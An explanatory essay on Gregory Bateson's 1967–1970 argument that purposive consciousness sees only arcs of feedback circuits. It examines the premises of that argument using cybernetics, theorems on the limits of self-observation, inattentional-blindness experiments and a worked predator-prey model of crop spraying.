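# Bateson on conscious purpose: why a mind that sees parts of feedback circuits acts unwisely, and what technology adds

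## What did Bateson argue about conscious purpose?

Between 1967 and 1970, the English anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) argued that conscious plans have results the planner did not foresee, and that modern technology makes those results larger. In his view, a person who consciously plans to get something sees a short chain of causes leading to it, but the world consists largely of closed loops, in which effects act back on their own causes. Bateson used the term "conscious purpose" for the wanted result together with the steps a person consciously plans in order to reach it.

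### From New Guinea to cybernetics

Bateson was the son of William Bateson, one of the founders of genetics, and took a degree in natural sciences at Cambridge before he turned to anthropology. He worked among the Iatmul people of New Guinea from 1929 and, later in the 1930s, in Bali with his wife, the American anthropologist Margaret Mead. He never held a regular post in a university anthropology department, according to the Institute for Intercultural Studies' *Gregory Bateson (1904-1980)* (1982), an obituary that first ran in *American Anthropologist*.

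Bateson's early idea of "schismogenesis" prepared him for his later work. He coined the word for exchanges that build on themselves, as when one man's boast draws a bigger boast from his rival. He found such sequences rare in Bali and wondered what kept them in check.

In a 1973 letter to his literary agent, which Brockman (2004) printed in full in *Gregory Bateson*, Bateson described how he became interested in feedback. Shortly before he went overseas for American intelligence in the Second World War, he met the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were excited about "feedback" in electronic machinery. Bored and frustrated for much of the war, he comforted himself by thinking about self-correcting circuits. When he returned, he went straight to the Macy Foundation in New York to ask for a conference on the subject, and learned that McCulloch had made the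 same request a week before. The Macy conferences brought Bateson together with the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann. Wiener named the new field cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies.

### The engine and its governor

The standard example in cybernetics is the steam engine governor, which is much older than the word "cybernetics". It has a pair of heavy balls on hinged arms, which spin on a shaft that the engine turns. When the load on the engine drops, the engine speeds up and the balls swing outward. Their arms pull a valve partly shut, less steam gets through, and the engine slows. When the load rises, the engine slows, the balls swing inward, and the valve opens, which lets in more steam and speeds the engine up.

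The causes here form a circuit, in which the engine's speed moves the balls, the balls move the valve, and the valve changes the engine's speed. A circuit that counteracts a change in this way is called negative feedback. The correction depends on one link that works in reverse. In *Conscious Purpose versus Nature* (1968), Bateson described this link as a place where more of one thing means less of the next, as when the balls diverge more widely and the engine gets less fuel. He added that the circuit corrects itself only "if you are lucky and things balance out".

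A little arithmetic shows the role of luck. If the engine runs *d* revolutions a minute too fast, and one trip round the circuit removes a fraction *k* of the error, the remaining error is (1 − *k*)*d*. Suppose the initial error is 8 revolutions a minute.

- If *k* is 0.5, the error goes 8, 4, 2, 1 and dies away.
- If *k* is 2.5, the governor overreacts. The error goes 8, −12, 18, −27, and the engine lurches between too fast and too slow in ever wider swings.
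- If someone connects the valve backwards, so that *k* is −0.5, more speed brings more steam, and the error goes 8, 12, 18, 27.

The backwards valve is an example of regenerative feedback (also called positive feedback), in which a circuit amplifies a change. The accelerating growth that results is called a runaway. The formula is linear in the mathematical sense, although it describes circular causation. Bateson used "lineal" for causation that runs from A to B to C and does not return.

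Bateson defined a circuit more abstractly in a conference paper, *Pathologies of Epistemology* (1969), as a closed pathway, or a network of pathways, along which differences travel. He had in mind the difference between a stone, which moves with the energy of a kick, and a dog, which responds to a kick with energy from its own metabolism. In living circuits, then, the size of the push is a poor guide to the size of the response.

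Bateson found both kinds of feedback throughout nature. He told his London audience that an English oak wood holds perhaps a thousand species, each of which must be able to produce more young than it needs to replace the parents, or it dies out. Every population is therefore a regenerative circuit that would run away if competition and mutual dependence among the species did not hold it in check. He credited the idea to Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin and had compared the struggle for existence to a steam engine. If the thrushes in the wood were killed, some populations would follow exponential curves until they reached a new stopping place.

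The new stopping place may be bad. If only the food supply limits a population, the survivors are half starved and have already overgrazed the land. Bateson concluded that a sound control must respond to a harmless signal. For instance, a mild excess of carbon dioxide triggers the breathing reflex well before oxygen runs short. A diver who learns to ignore that signal and stays down is in serious danger.

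### Prohibition: one variable steady, the others moving

Homeostasis is the holding of a variable within limits by negative feedback. The engine's speed, for example, stays the same only because the steam supply keeps changing. Bateson liked to reverse the French proverb and say that the more something is the same, the more it changes. In *Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation* (1968), he explained that to keep a variable V1 constant, V2 and V3 have to change. But V2 and V3 may be under control themselves, or may be linked to V4 and V5, which then change too. A disturbance that seems not to affect V1 may be spreading slowly through the rest of the system. He thought of this spread as a kind of learning, with acclimation and addiction as special cases.

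His example was Prohibition, the ban on alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933. He argued that American society reacted to keep the supply of alcohol constant. Bootlegging became a profession, and the police changed to control the bootleggers. When repeal came up, one could expect the bootleggers, and possibly the police, to favour keeping the ban. The system had neutralised the ban's first effect and then come to depend on the ban.

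Bateson did not spell out the circuit that kept the alcohol flowing, but it is easy to fill in. A ban makes alcohol scarce, which raises the price. The high price draws in people willing to break the law, and their sales make alcohol less scarce. The drinkers want a drink and the sellers want money, and together their actions keep the supply roughly constant without anyone having to intend it.

Bateson gave no figures for how much Americans drank before and during Prohibition, so the example is not evidence that the supply held steady. "Constancy" is surely too strong a word for any real market. The example does show that a measure can miss its target and still change the conditions around it, and that repeal does not restore the starting point, because by then there are bootleggers and a police force organised around them.

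### The argument in six premises

In the London lecture, Bateson retold the story of Eden with two apes. They stack boxes to reach a fruit and become almost drunk with the discovery that they can make a plan, follow steps A, B and C, and get D. They then do everything that way, and soon the topsoil disappears. In his 1968 paper, written to open a conference, Bateson made the argument more soberly in twenty numbered paragraphs. The argument in these two texts can be stated as six premises.

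1. Organisms, societies and ecosystems are networks of circuits. Each contains regenerative circuits that would run away if other circuits did not hold them in check.
2. Consciousness receives a small part of the mind. Bateson used "total mind" for all of a person's mental processes, and he compared consciousness to the screen of a television set, which cannot show all the workings of the set.
3. Purpose selects that part. What reaches consciousness is a systematic sample, and what the person wants has a large share in deciding what goes into it.
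4. The selected part shows arcs. An arc is a stretch of a circuit without the part that closes it. The planner sees that B leads to C and that C leads to D, which is desirable, and does not see how D acts back on B.
5. Action that people plan on arcs disturbs the circuits. Someone who sets out to change one variable tends to overlook the homeostatic network round it, as with the insecticide that also kills the birds that eat insects.
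6. Technology enlarges the disturbance, because the power of purposive consciousness over its environment has grown very fast in the last hundred years.

The sixth premise, about technology, explains Bateson's alarm. He raised an objection himself, asking why anyone should worry now when people have had consciousness and purpose for at least a million years. He answered that people now carry out their purposes with machinery, transport, weapons, medicine and pesticides. The first five premises alone describe a permanent human weakness that the species has so far survived.

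The step from the fourth premise to the fifth depends on an unlisted assumption that consciousness has feedback into the rest of the mind. Without that feedback, its partial view would not affect what people do and so would do no damage. Bateson saw this and wrote that "we presume" the feedback exists. He also admitted that its effects were almost unknown and urgently needed investigation.

The second gap in the argument is larger in practice. Every plan leaves something out, and most plans work well enough. An arc is a good guide when the rest of the circuit is weak or slow, or when it closes somewhere that doesn't matter to the planner. Bateson did not deny this. He told his listeners in 1969 that people fly to Hawaii and read papers on psychiatry in spite of very deep errors about the world, and that the erroneous premises "in fact, work", up to a certain limit. The argument therefore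 cannot show that any particular plan will go wrong, because that depends on how strong the missing part of the circuit is and how soon its effects will be felt.

Bateson stated his conclusion with very different degrees of confidence. He made the strongest claim in *Style, Grace, and Information in Primitive Art* (Bateson, 1967), where he wrote that purposive rationality without the help of art, religion, dream and the like is "necessarily pathogenic and destructive of life". A year later he was more careful, writing that it "may well be" that consciousness contains systematic distortions of view, and that very little is known of the rules by which it selects. The careful version is the better one to test, since a single harmless plan made without the help of art, religion, dream or the like would be a counterexample to the strong one.

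### Wisdom

Bateson thought purposive planning lacks wisdom, a word he used in a narrow sense. In the 1967 paper, it means "a sense or recognition of the fact of circuitry". In *Conscious Purpose versus Nature*, it means knowledge of the larger interactive system, which is likely to produce exponential curves of change if disturbed. Later in the same lecture, he used it to mean recognizing such knowledge and being guided by it.

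These definitions have different requirements. If the second premise is right, a conscious mind cannot have detailed knowledge of the whole system. But anyone can be aware that there is a circuit, even one that nobody can trace. That awareness alone changes how a person acts, because someone who expects an effect to come back will look for the return path or go more slowly. Being guided by what one knows is a separate requirement, since the diver may know all about carbon dioxide and stay down anyway.

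By Bateson's definitions, wisdom means knowing the larger interactive system and being guided by that knowledge. Neither skill nor information is enough. Bateson said medicine had become a "bag of tricks", some of them very valuable, but lacked wisdom. The knowledge need not all be conscious, which matters because Bateson held that most of the mind is unconscious.

### The texts and their dates

Bateson collected his papers on conscious purpose in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). He wrote each for a particular occasion, with audiences ranging from student radicals to state senators.

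- *Style, Grace, and Information in Primitive Art*, 1967: a position paper for a conference of the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropology, on primitive art.
- *Conscious Purpose versus Nature*, July 1967: a lecture to the Congress on the Dialectics of Liberation in London.
- *Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation*, July 1968: the position paper for a Wenner-Gren conference of the same name, which Bateson chaired at Burg Wartenstein in Austria from 17 to 24 July.
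- *Pathologies of Epistemology*, 1969: a paper for the Second Conference on Mental Health in Asia and the Pacific, in Hawaii. Epistemology here means a person's working assumptions about how we know things. Bateson argued in it that the unit of survival is the organism plus its environment, so that an organism which destroys its environment destroys itself.
- *Form, Substance, and Difference*, 9 January 1970: the annual Korzybski Memorial Lecture of the Institute of General Semantics, on what kind of thing "organism plus environment" is.
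- *The Roots of Ecological Crisis*, March 1970: testimony to a committee of the Hawaii State Senate, on behalf of a University of Hawaii committee, for a bill to set up an environmental office. The bill passed.

Bateson gave the London lecture on 17 July 1967, after an introduction by the psychiatrist R. D. Laing, according to the archive entry for the transcript, Villon Films' *Dialectics Of Liberation* (1967). A footnote in the 1972 book wrongly dates the lecture to August 1968, and later reprints have copied the mistake. *The Dialectics of Liberation* (Cooper, 1968), the volume of speeches from the congress, gives the congress dates as 15 to 30 July 1967. Cooper was one of the four psychiatrists who organised the congress. The wrong year in the footnote may have come from the volume's publication in 1968.

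Given the correction, the lecture, which discusses apes and President Johnson's troubles in Vietnam, is the earlier of the two central texts. Bateson wrote the more guarded paper for a working conference that opened exactly a year later. Where their claims differ in strength, it is fair to treat the paper as his more considered statement.

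## Why can consciousness hold only a biased sample of the mind?

Bateson's second premise is that only a small sample of the mind reaches consciousness, and his third is that purpose biases that sample. He supported the second with one argument from logic and another from economy. The third matters more to the rest of his case, but he supported it mostly with examples. A small sample does no harm if it is fair. For example, pollsters can estimate a whole country's opinion to within about three percentage points by questioning about a thousand people.

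### The television set that reports on itself

In the London lecture, Bateson imagined a television set that shows on its screen everything happening inside the set. The set would need extra circuits to report those events, then more circuits to report what happens in the extra ones, and so on without end. He concluded that no mind can be conscious of all its own workings, and that this "follows logically from the relationship between part and whole".

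He also made the stronger claim that each extra report lowers the percentage of the set's events that are reported. This isn't generally true. Suppose the set has 1,000 parts, the screen reports on 10 of them, and each new report takes 5 new parts. Coverage, the percentage reported, starts at 1%. After one more report it is 11 parts out of 1,005, or 1.09%. As more reports are added, it keeps rising and approaches but never reaches 20%. If each report takes *c* new parts, coverage approaches 1/*c*, and another report lowers it only when it is already above 1/*c*.

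The regress also doesn't prove that complete reporting is impossible, because an endless series can have a finite sum. If one reporting part could cover ten others, the 1,000 parts would need 100 reporters, those 100 would need 10 more, and those 10 would need 1 more. About 112 reporters could cover all 1,000 parts and themselves.

The obstacle to a total report is the amount of detail it needs. Ten parts that are each either on or off have 1,024 joint states, and a single on/off reporting part can distinguish only two. If the parts vary independently, a fully detailed report therefore needs at least one reporting part for each part reported. Each new reporting part covers one part but is itself unreported, so the number of unreported parts never falls. The percentage of parts reported can still get as close to 100 as one likes. Logic rules out a total report but allows a nearly total one,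 so Bateson needed some other reason to think that consciousness is small.

### Observers inside the systems they observe

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, later proved an exact version of the point about part and whole by showing that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or partly random.

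The physics paper *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the core of the theorem, though it disputes a further conclusion Breuer drew about quantum measurement. If two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer cannot tell them apart, and at least one such pair always exists.

A simple model, which involves no regress, is a row of three lamps with the first as the observer. The row has eight possible states, and the first lamp has two. When the first lamp is on, the other two can be in any of four arrangements, and the first lamp is the same in all four.

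Breuer's theorem applies only to present states. An observer may still inspect one part after another and build up a picture, though it will be partly out of date by the time it is finished. The theorem also does not imply that the states an observer cannot tell apart differ in any way that matters. For example, a person loses nothing useful by being unable to distinguish two arrangements of the molecules in her own blood.

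Another limit applies to a mind of any size. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) described any machine or person that observes, predicts or remembers as an "inference device", which has a setup and gives a yes-or-no answer. A device infers a fact about the world if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees the right answer. Wolpert proved that for every device there is at least one yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer.

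For example, if a device is asked whether its answer to this question will be "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. So no device, however large, can infer itself. In Wolpert's own example, a device asked to predict a later state of the universe fails even when its program already contains the correct answer.

Wolpert proved that two devices cannot infer each other if each can be set up in any way, regardless of how the other is set up. This may not stop a mind from getting round the limit by splitting into two halves that watch each other, because two halves of one brain probably aren't that independent. He also showed that for any single fact there is some possible device that infers it, and he remarked that the limits often don't matter, since people usually want answers to particular questions. A mind may still know a good deal about its own motives, even if there is always some trick question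 it cannot answer correctly.

Some recent work in physics also concerns observers with limited knowledge, but the limits have a different origin. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) describes a toy world of classical particles that obey deterministic laws. The observer is also made of particles, and its records consist only of positions, never momenta (roughly, mass times velocity). It can learn some properties of an object only by giving up others, and it can never learn the object's complete state. An observer that tries to measure itself by adding more pointers runs into an infinite regress much like Bateson's.

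*The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) finds that, in a toy world, an observer's knowledge of everything else is limited even when it has complete access to its own state. This limit applies to repeatable measurements, which give the same result when made again. It comes from the way the particles interact, and nobody has shown that anything similar restricts what brains can know at the scale of moods, plans and habits.

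None of these results rules out a short and accurate self-description. Some programs take no input and print their own source code, and a theorem that the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 implies that such programs exist in every general-purpose programming language. The program stores a coded copy of its instructions and uses the copy twice, first decoding it to print the instructions and then printing it as it stands. There is no infinite regress because the copy doesn't need to contain another copy.

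But source code stays the same while a program runs. If the program had to print every state it passed through, including those during printing, Bateson's difficulty would return. The television argument therefore doesn't rule out a mind that holds a correct account of how it works without a running report of everything it is doing. That compressed account may be the one that matters for wisdom in Bateson's 1967 sense, which requires only an awareness of circuits.

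### What habit puts out of sight

Bateson thought consciousness was small as well as incomplete because every conscious report needs circuitry, so an organism has to limit consciousness to what it can't deal with unconsciously. He assumed here that consciousness does something useful, which he thought probable but admitted nobody had ever demonstrated.

Habit reduces the need for conscious thought. Bateson took from the Victorian writer Samuel Butler the idea that the better an organism knows something, the less conscious it is of knowing it. When Bateson once complimented a carpenter on how surely he worked, the man replied that it was only like using a typewriter, in that you have to be able to do it without thinking.

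Bateson thought that as habits form, general premises that stay true for a long time sink out of awareness, while particular conclusions remain conscious. A lion can stop being aware that zebras are prey, because that will be as true tomorrow as today, but it has to stay aware of how this particular zebra is dodging over this particular ground.

The drawback is that sunk premises are hard to examine, because a person draws conclusions from them without seeing what they are. This bias doesn't depend on what anyone wants at the moment. It is helpful most of the time, and Bateson didn't want to get rid of it. He counted habit, the hidden processes of perception and the metaphorical thinking of dreams as necessary kinds of unconsciousness, and thought that only the store of repressed memories might be dispensable.

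Bateson's account of the lion has a weakness. He wrote as if organisms can sink what is permanently true into the unconscious, but habits form through repetition, and a false premise gets repeated too if it causes no immediate trouble. A true premise can also stop being true. An English pedestrian in Paris looks right before stepping off the kerb, but the traffic comes from the left. He doesn't think to check the habit because it protected him for forty years at home.

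### What purpose lets through

Bateson denied that anyone can infer the rest of the mind from consciousness, because what reaches consciousness has been selected. Someone who sees the tip of an iceberg can guess what lies under the water, because the waterline divides the ice without regard to what any piece is like. Bateson thought the selection for consciousness also cut across the connections between things, a further claim that needs its own argument. He was not thinking mainly of people hiding unpleasant facts from themselves, which he said would only make them optimistic.

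Bateson gave an example from his own lecturing. He noticed who was paying attention and who understood because he wanted people to follow what he said. He called what he saw a myth, but said it might be quite correct.

His larger example was medicine, where purpose determines both where researchers look and when they stop. Once they had a polio vaccine, he said, the money and effort moved on to cancer, and nobody learned much more about how polio fits into the workings of the body. This claim is about how institutions spend money, so it illustrates his view of the individual mind but is not evidence for it.

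In the 1968 conference paper, Bateson wrote that if consciousness deals only with a skewed sample, the conscious view must differ systematically from the truth. His 1967 paper had claimed this of any systematically selected sample, which is too broad. An inspector who takes every hundredth bottle off a production line selects systematically, and the sample is usually fair. A sample misleads only when the selection rule is related to the question being asked. A hungry man who notices only restaurants may learn very accurately what dinner costs in a town, but he will misjudge what share of its shops are restaurants.

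So the same sample can be good for one question and bad for another. This helps Bateson's argument, which needs the sample to be good for reaching a goal but poor for learning what else reaching it will bring about. He didn't claim that purposive people are bad at getting what they want. Showing that the sample is biased is therefore not enough, and one also has to ask whether the bias bears on the question a planner ought to be asking.

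Bateson admitted that "of the rules and preferences of this selection, very little is known", and added that purpose and attention themselves still needed definition. Without those definitions, the premise that people notice what serves their purposes could easily be empty. If we can learn what people want only from what they notice, the premise can never fail. A fair test has to fix the purpose in advance, for instance by giving people a task, and then see what reaches consciousness.

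### Evidence that awareness is small

Bateson relied on demonstrations by Adelbert Ames, an American who studied visual perception. In the best known, the viewer looks with one eye through a peephole into a distorted room. The floor slopes and the back wall is angled, but Ames shaped the room so that its image at the peephole matches that of an ordinary rectangular room, and that is what the viewer sees. Two people of the same height standing in the back corners look like a giant and a dwarf, and the illusion persists even after the viewer learns how the room is built.

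Bateson concluded from Ames's demonstrations that people see using rules of perspective that they are unaware of and cannot switch off. The demonstrations support this, and anyone can repeat them. But they don't support the third premise. The viewer sees a giant and a dwarf whatever he wants, so this part of the editing does not follow his momentary purposes.

People are also poor at reporting the causes of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by giving whatever cause seems plausible, without looking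 inward at all.

The stocking test is hard to pass, however, because the effect of position shows up only in the totals. Some of the people who chose the right-hand pair would have chosen the same pair in any position, so a person who denied that position had influenced her may have been correct.

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew what each person had chosen. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in about 13% of these trials, or about 26% when later suspicions were counted generously. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by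 citing a feature that only the wrong face had.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues later repeated the trick in a supermarket with 180 shoppers, who tasted jam and smelled tea. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, even though these were products they might have bought.

These experiments show that people's explanations of their choices can fail to match the choices they made. They are weaker evidence about how much of the mind is conscious in general, because choosing between two strangers' faces matters little, and people may keep better track of decisions they care about. The experiments also don't show what shapes the explanations. A plausible story would sound the same whether it came from the speaker's purposes or only from common beliefs about why people like faces.

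### Evidence that purpose does the choosing

The best evidence for the third premise comes from an experiment on attention that Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris reported in *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999). They showed people a short film of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and the other in black, and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked across the scene for about five seconds. Of 192 viewers, 46% failed to notice anything unusual.

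That figure belongs with the evidence on size, since it shows that much in plain view never reaches awareness. Another comparison bears on purpose. The gorilla was black, and 58% of viewers counting the black team's passes noticed it, against 27% of those counting the white team's. The experimenters assigned the tasks, so the comparison meets the requirement that the purpose be fixed in advance. Changing the task roughly doubled the chance that the same kind of event would reach awareness.

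Steven Most, Simons, Chabris and colleagues found a sharper version of the effect in *How Not to Be Seen* (2001). Their participants watched moving black and white shapes and counted how often the shapes of one colour bounced off the edges of the screen. When an unexpected cross drifted across, nearly everyone noticed it if it was the colour they were following, and almost nobody did if it was the colour they were ignoring. Skill does not remove the blindness. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe reported that 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for small nodules missed a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a nodule, inserted in the last scan. Eye tracking showed that most of the 20 had looked straight at it. All the radiologists had the same task, so this study is weaker evidence about purpose than the other two.

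The word "blindness" may be too strong. In 2025 Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone and colleagues reported, from experiments with very large numbers of participants, that people who said they had noticed nothing unusual could still guess the unexpected object's position, colour or shape better than chance. Some may have seen something faintly and been unwilling to say so. Others may have taken in the information without becoming aware of it, as Bateson would have expected. If the first explanation is right, the older experiments understate how much people see. The difference between tasks would still need explaining, though it might come partly from what people are willing to report.

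In these experiments, people notice things that resemble what they are looking for, even when those things aren't useful to them. Seeing the black gorilla didn't help viewers count passes, but those watching the players in black shirts still saw it more often. Purpose works here through a crude filter, such as "attend to dark things", which also admits irrelevant things that match.

The experiments also cover only seconds or minutes of looking at a screen. Bateson's third premise concerns what people know of their own minds, and he applied it to what doctors know of the body and what presidents know of a war. People can spend months learning about these things, and they can look again, ask somebody else, or read a report by someone with different purposes. None of the attention studies tested whether the filter persists under those conditions. A viewer who misses the gorilla sees it at once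 on a second showing, when there are no passes to count.

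## Why does purpose show arcs and not whole circuits?

The attention experiments show that people who are counting one thing often miss another. Bateson made a more specific claim in his fourth premise, that a person with a purpose tends to miss the links through which the result of an action comes back to change the conditions that led to it. If he was right, planners tend to overlook the feedback that can undo their plans.

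### Where attention stops

In paragraph 14 of his 1968 conference paper, Bateson described how a person who wants D works out that B would produce C and C would produce D, and so starts with B. If the mind and the world do not in general have this lineal structure, he argued, people who force it on them become blind to the circuits that exist, because their attention picks out only arcs of those circuits.

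He did not explain in that paragraph why wanting something should cut a circuit at this point, but a reason is easy to reconstruct. Someone who wants D asks what would bring it about and finds C, then asks what would bring about C and finds B. She can do B, so she stops searching. She never needed to ask what D will do once she has it, or what else B will do along the way. In the London lecture, Bateson described consciousness as a short-cut device for getting quickly at what a person next wants, whether that is dinner, a Beethoven sonata or money. A search that stops at the first workable path will usually stop before it has traced the circuit back to its start.

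A woman might drink coffee at five in the afternoon because she is tired. Coffee contains caffeine and caffeine wakes her up, so every step in her reasoning is true. But the caffeine also keeps her awake that night, so she is more tired the next afternoon and wants coffee again. Her plan covers only one hour of a circuit that takes a day to close.

She may know all this, as most coffee drinkers do. A person can leave a link out of a plan and still be aware of it, just as a shopper who leaves prices off her list still knows that milk costs money. Bateson moved without comment from the claim that plans omit links to the claim that planners are unaware of them. He needed the second, stronger claim, because a planner who knows about the return path can still consider it when she decides whether to go ahead.

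Bateson's views on habit may help explain why purpose shows only arcs. He thought people lose awareness of general premises that keep working. Lineal planning works most of the time, so people may lose awareness of its premise that effects run forward and stop. A planner would then never think to look for a return path, which is worse than forgetting one on a particular occasion. Bateson treated his account of purpose and consciousness as a conjecture. Paragraph 14 begins "It is suggested", and he claims there only that circuits "tend" to be imperceptible, insofar as purpose decides what reaches consciousness.

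### Adam blames God, and himself

In Bateson's version of Eden, the two apes who stacked the boxes throw out of the Garden the idea that they and the Garden are systems. Bateson equated this with casting out God. After the topsoil disappears, some plants become weeds, some animals become pests, and Adam has to work much harder for his food. He concludes that God is vengeful and that he should never have eaten the apple.

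Bateson pointed out that a parable is not data about human behaviour. This one also doesn't explain how the soil was lost, since standing on boxes would not wash it away and he did not describe the later projects that did. The part about blame is more useful because it suggests why people might fail to discover a circuit even after it has spoiled their plans.

Bateson described a man who has done what seemed like common sense and is now in a mess. The man does not quite know what caused it and feels it is unfair. Because he does not see himself as part of the system that contains the mess, he blames either the rest of the system or himself. Bateson supposed that President Johnson was explaining Vietnam to himself in one of these ways, or in some mixture that suited his temperament. Bateson saw the same pattern in troubled families, whose members blame each other or sometimes themselves. He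 called both kinds of blame arrogant because both assume that one person has total power over a system he is only part of.

Whether a planner blames someone else or himself, he still sees only an arc of the circuit. If he thinks a wicked person spoiled a sound plan, the remedy is to stop that person and try again. If he thinks he has sinned, he may try again with better intentions. Neither response leads him to look for the part of the circuit he missed. Bateson added that the mess left by a failed plan shortens the time span of planning, because there is always an emergency. He did not call this a regenerative circuit, but it would be one, since short-term plans make messes that lead people to plan over even shorter periods. He said that planning "inevitably" becomes more short-term, which is too strong, as some governments hold long inquiries after a disaster.

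Bateson also explained why the obvious can be hard to see. People keep their opinions steady much as they keep their body temperature steady, and when a fact would upset too much, they sidetrack it. He compared the result to a pearl, the coating an oyster puts round a piece of grit. On this account, the mind is a homeostatic system that keeps a picture constant by changing what it lets in.

Bateson said psychologists call this kind of blame "projection", but they use that word for attributing one's own feelings to someone else, so it does not fit a man who blames himself. The charge of arrogance is also too sweeping. Johnson did not control the war, but he did decide how many American soldiers to send, and people can hold him responsible for that without thinking he had total power.

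### A farmer sprays a field

A small model supplies the kind of mechanism that the parable lacks. Suppose a field has N insects, which eat the crop, and P birds, which eat the insects. The farmer sprays. If the spray kills both, the two populations change as follows:

dN/dt = rN − aNP − qN

dP/dt = baNP − mP − qP

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the numbers change, with time in months. The letters stand for these quantities:

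- r = 1 is the rate at which the insects would multiply if there were no birds and no spray.
- a = 0.01 is the rate at which each bird eats its way through the insects, about 1% of them a month.
- b = 0.1 is the number of new birds for each insect eaten.
- m = 0.5 is the birds' ordinary death rate.
- q is the rate at which the spray kills.

These numbers make the arithmetic easy and do not describe a real field. One new bird for every ten insects is far too many, for instance, but N could be measured in thousands of insects.

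The two populations rise and fall in cycles. More insects feed more birds, more birds eat the insects down, the birds then go hungry, and the insects recover. Dividing the first equation by N gives the insects' per-capita growth rate, r − aP − q. Over a full cycle the insects end where they began, so this rate must average zero, and the number of birds must therefore average (r − q)/a. The same step on the second equation shows that the number of insects averages (m + q)/(ba).

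With no spray, the field averages 500 insects and 100 birds. With q = 0.3, a spray that kills both species changes the averages to 800 insects and 70 birds. If the farmer finds a chemical that kills only insects, q disappears from the second equation, and the averages are 500 insects and 70 birds.

| | Average insects | Average birds | Insects killed by spray, per month | Insects eaten by birds, per month |
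|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spray | 500 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Spray kills both | 800 | 70 | 240 | 560 |
| Spray kills only insects | 500 | 70 | 150 | 350 |

The farmer was right about every arc he relied on. Spray kills insects, 240 a month in the second row, and each death immediately leaves one fewer insect. Yet he ends up with 60% more insects than before he bought the spray, and spraying harder raises the average further.

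The insects' long-run average depends on the birds' death rate, not the insects' own. There must be just enough insects for the birds that hatch to replace the birds that die. When the spray kills birds, it takes more insects to feed enough chicks to replace them. Killing insects changes only the number of birds in the long run. A chemical that killed birds at the same rate but no insects would also leave the farmer with 800 insects.

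The early results are misleading. Suppose the field has 500 insects and 100 birds when the farmer starts using the chemical that kills both. The insects fall for about a month, to roughly 430. By then only about 70 birds are left, and the insects begin to recover. They pass 500 again soon after the second month and number more than 1,300 at about six months. A farmer who counts the insects after four weeks and then turns to other work will remember the spray as a success.

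The chemical that kills only insects fails less dramatically, but it illustrates paragraph 14 better. The first spray harms birds directly, so a careful farmer might have avoided the trouble by reading the label. The second only leaves the birds less to eat. Their number falls until birds and spray together kill 500 insects a month, as many as the birds used to kill alone. The farmer now pays for spray that kills 150 of those insects, and he has as many insects as before. He has overlooked the homeostatic network around the insects, as Bateson's fifth premise would lead one to expect.

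In this model, the way to reduce the insects is to help the birds. If nest boxes lowered the birds' death rate from 0.5 to 0.4, the field would average 400 insects. A farmer who wants fewer insects and asks what kills them will not think of the birds' death rate unless he also asks what keeps the insects at their present number.

### The Volterra principle

Ecologists call the first result the Volterra principle. A poison that kills predators and prey alike, in proportion to their numbers, raises the average number of prey and lowers the average number of predators. The equations are named after Alfred Lotka, an American, and Vito Volterra, an Italian mathematician, who arrived at them separately in the 1920s.

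Volterra was trying to explain a finding by his future son-in-law, the zoologist Umberto D'Ancona. In the catches sold at Adriatic ports, sharks, rays and other predators made up a larger share during the First World War, when there was less fishing. At Fiume the share rose from about 12% in 1914 to 36% in 1918, then fell to about 11% by 1923. Like the farmer's spray, nets take both predators and prey, so the equations imply that less fishing should favour the predators. The figures fit, but they are shares of what reached a market, so they don't show that there were fewer prey fish in the sea. War also changes where boats go and what they bring back.

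The model assumes that the birds eat only these insects and have unlimited appetites, and that the insects never run out of crop. It also assumes that births follow meals at once, that nothing enters or leaves the field, and that the spray kills at a steady rate forever. If the result depended on any one of these assumptions, it would matter little outside the model.

Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman examined this in *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008). They found that the principle still holds when the numbers in the equations change, and when the equations themselves change, for example to limit how many prey the habitat can support. It also held in simulations without such equations, where individual predators and prey moved, ate, bred and died. They concluded that this is because every model has a predator that depends on its prey and limits the prey's numbers.

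A limit on the number of insects makes little difference. Suppose the field can hold at most 2,000, so that they multiply more slowly as they approach that number. The birds' equation, which fixes the average number of insects, has not changed, so that average still rises from 500 to 800 under the first spray. The birds do worse than they would without the limit, falling from 75 to 30.

A limit on the birds matters much more. Suppose they fight over nesting places, so that each extra bird raises every bird's death rate by c. With c = 0.002, the field has 700 insects without spray, 940 with the spray that kills both species, and 640 with the spray that kills only insects, which now helps a little. If c is larger than a, which is 0.01 here, even the spray that kills both species reduces the insects. With c = 0.02, it cuts their number from 2,500 to 2,200, because the surviving birds gain so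 much from having fewer rivals.

At the extreme, the birds might eat mainly other food and stay at 100 whatever happened in the field. A chemical that spared them would then cut the insects by about a quarter every month until hardly any were left. The arc the farmer sees would include everything that affected the result, and he would be right to act on it. So the model does not prove that purposive action fails. The outcome depends on how strongly the birds respond to the insects, and the farmer cannot learn that by looking only at the insects. Finding out what happened with real insecticides such as DDT requires historical evidence.

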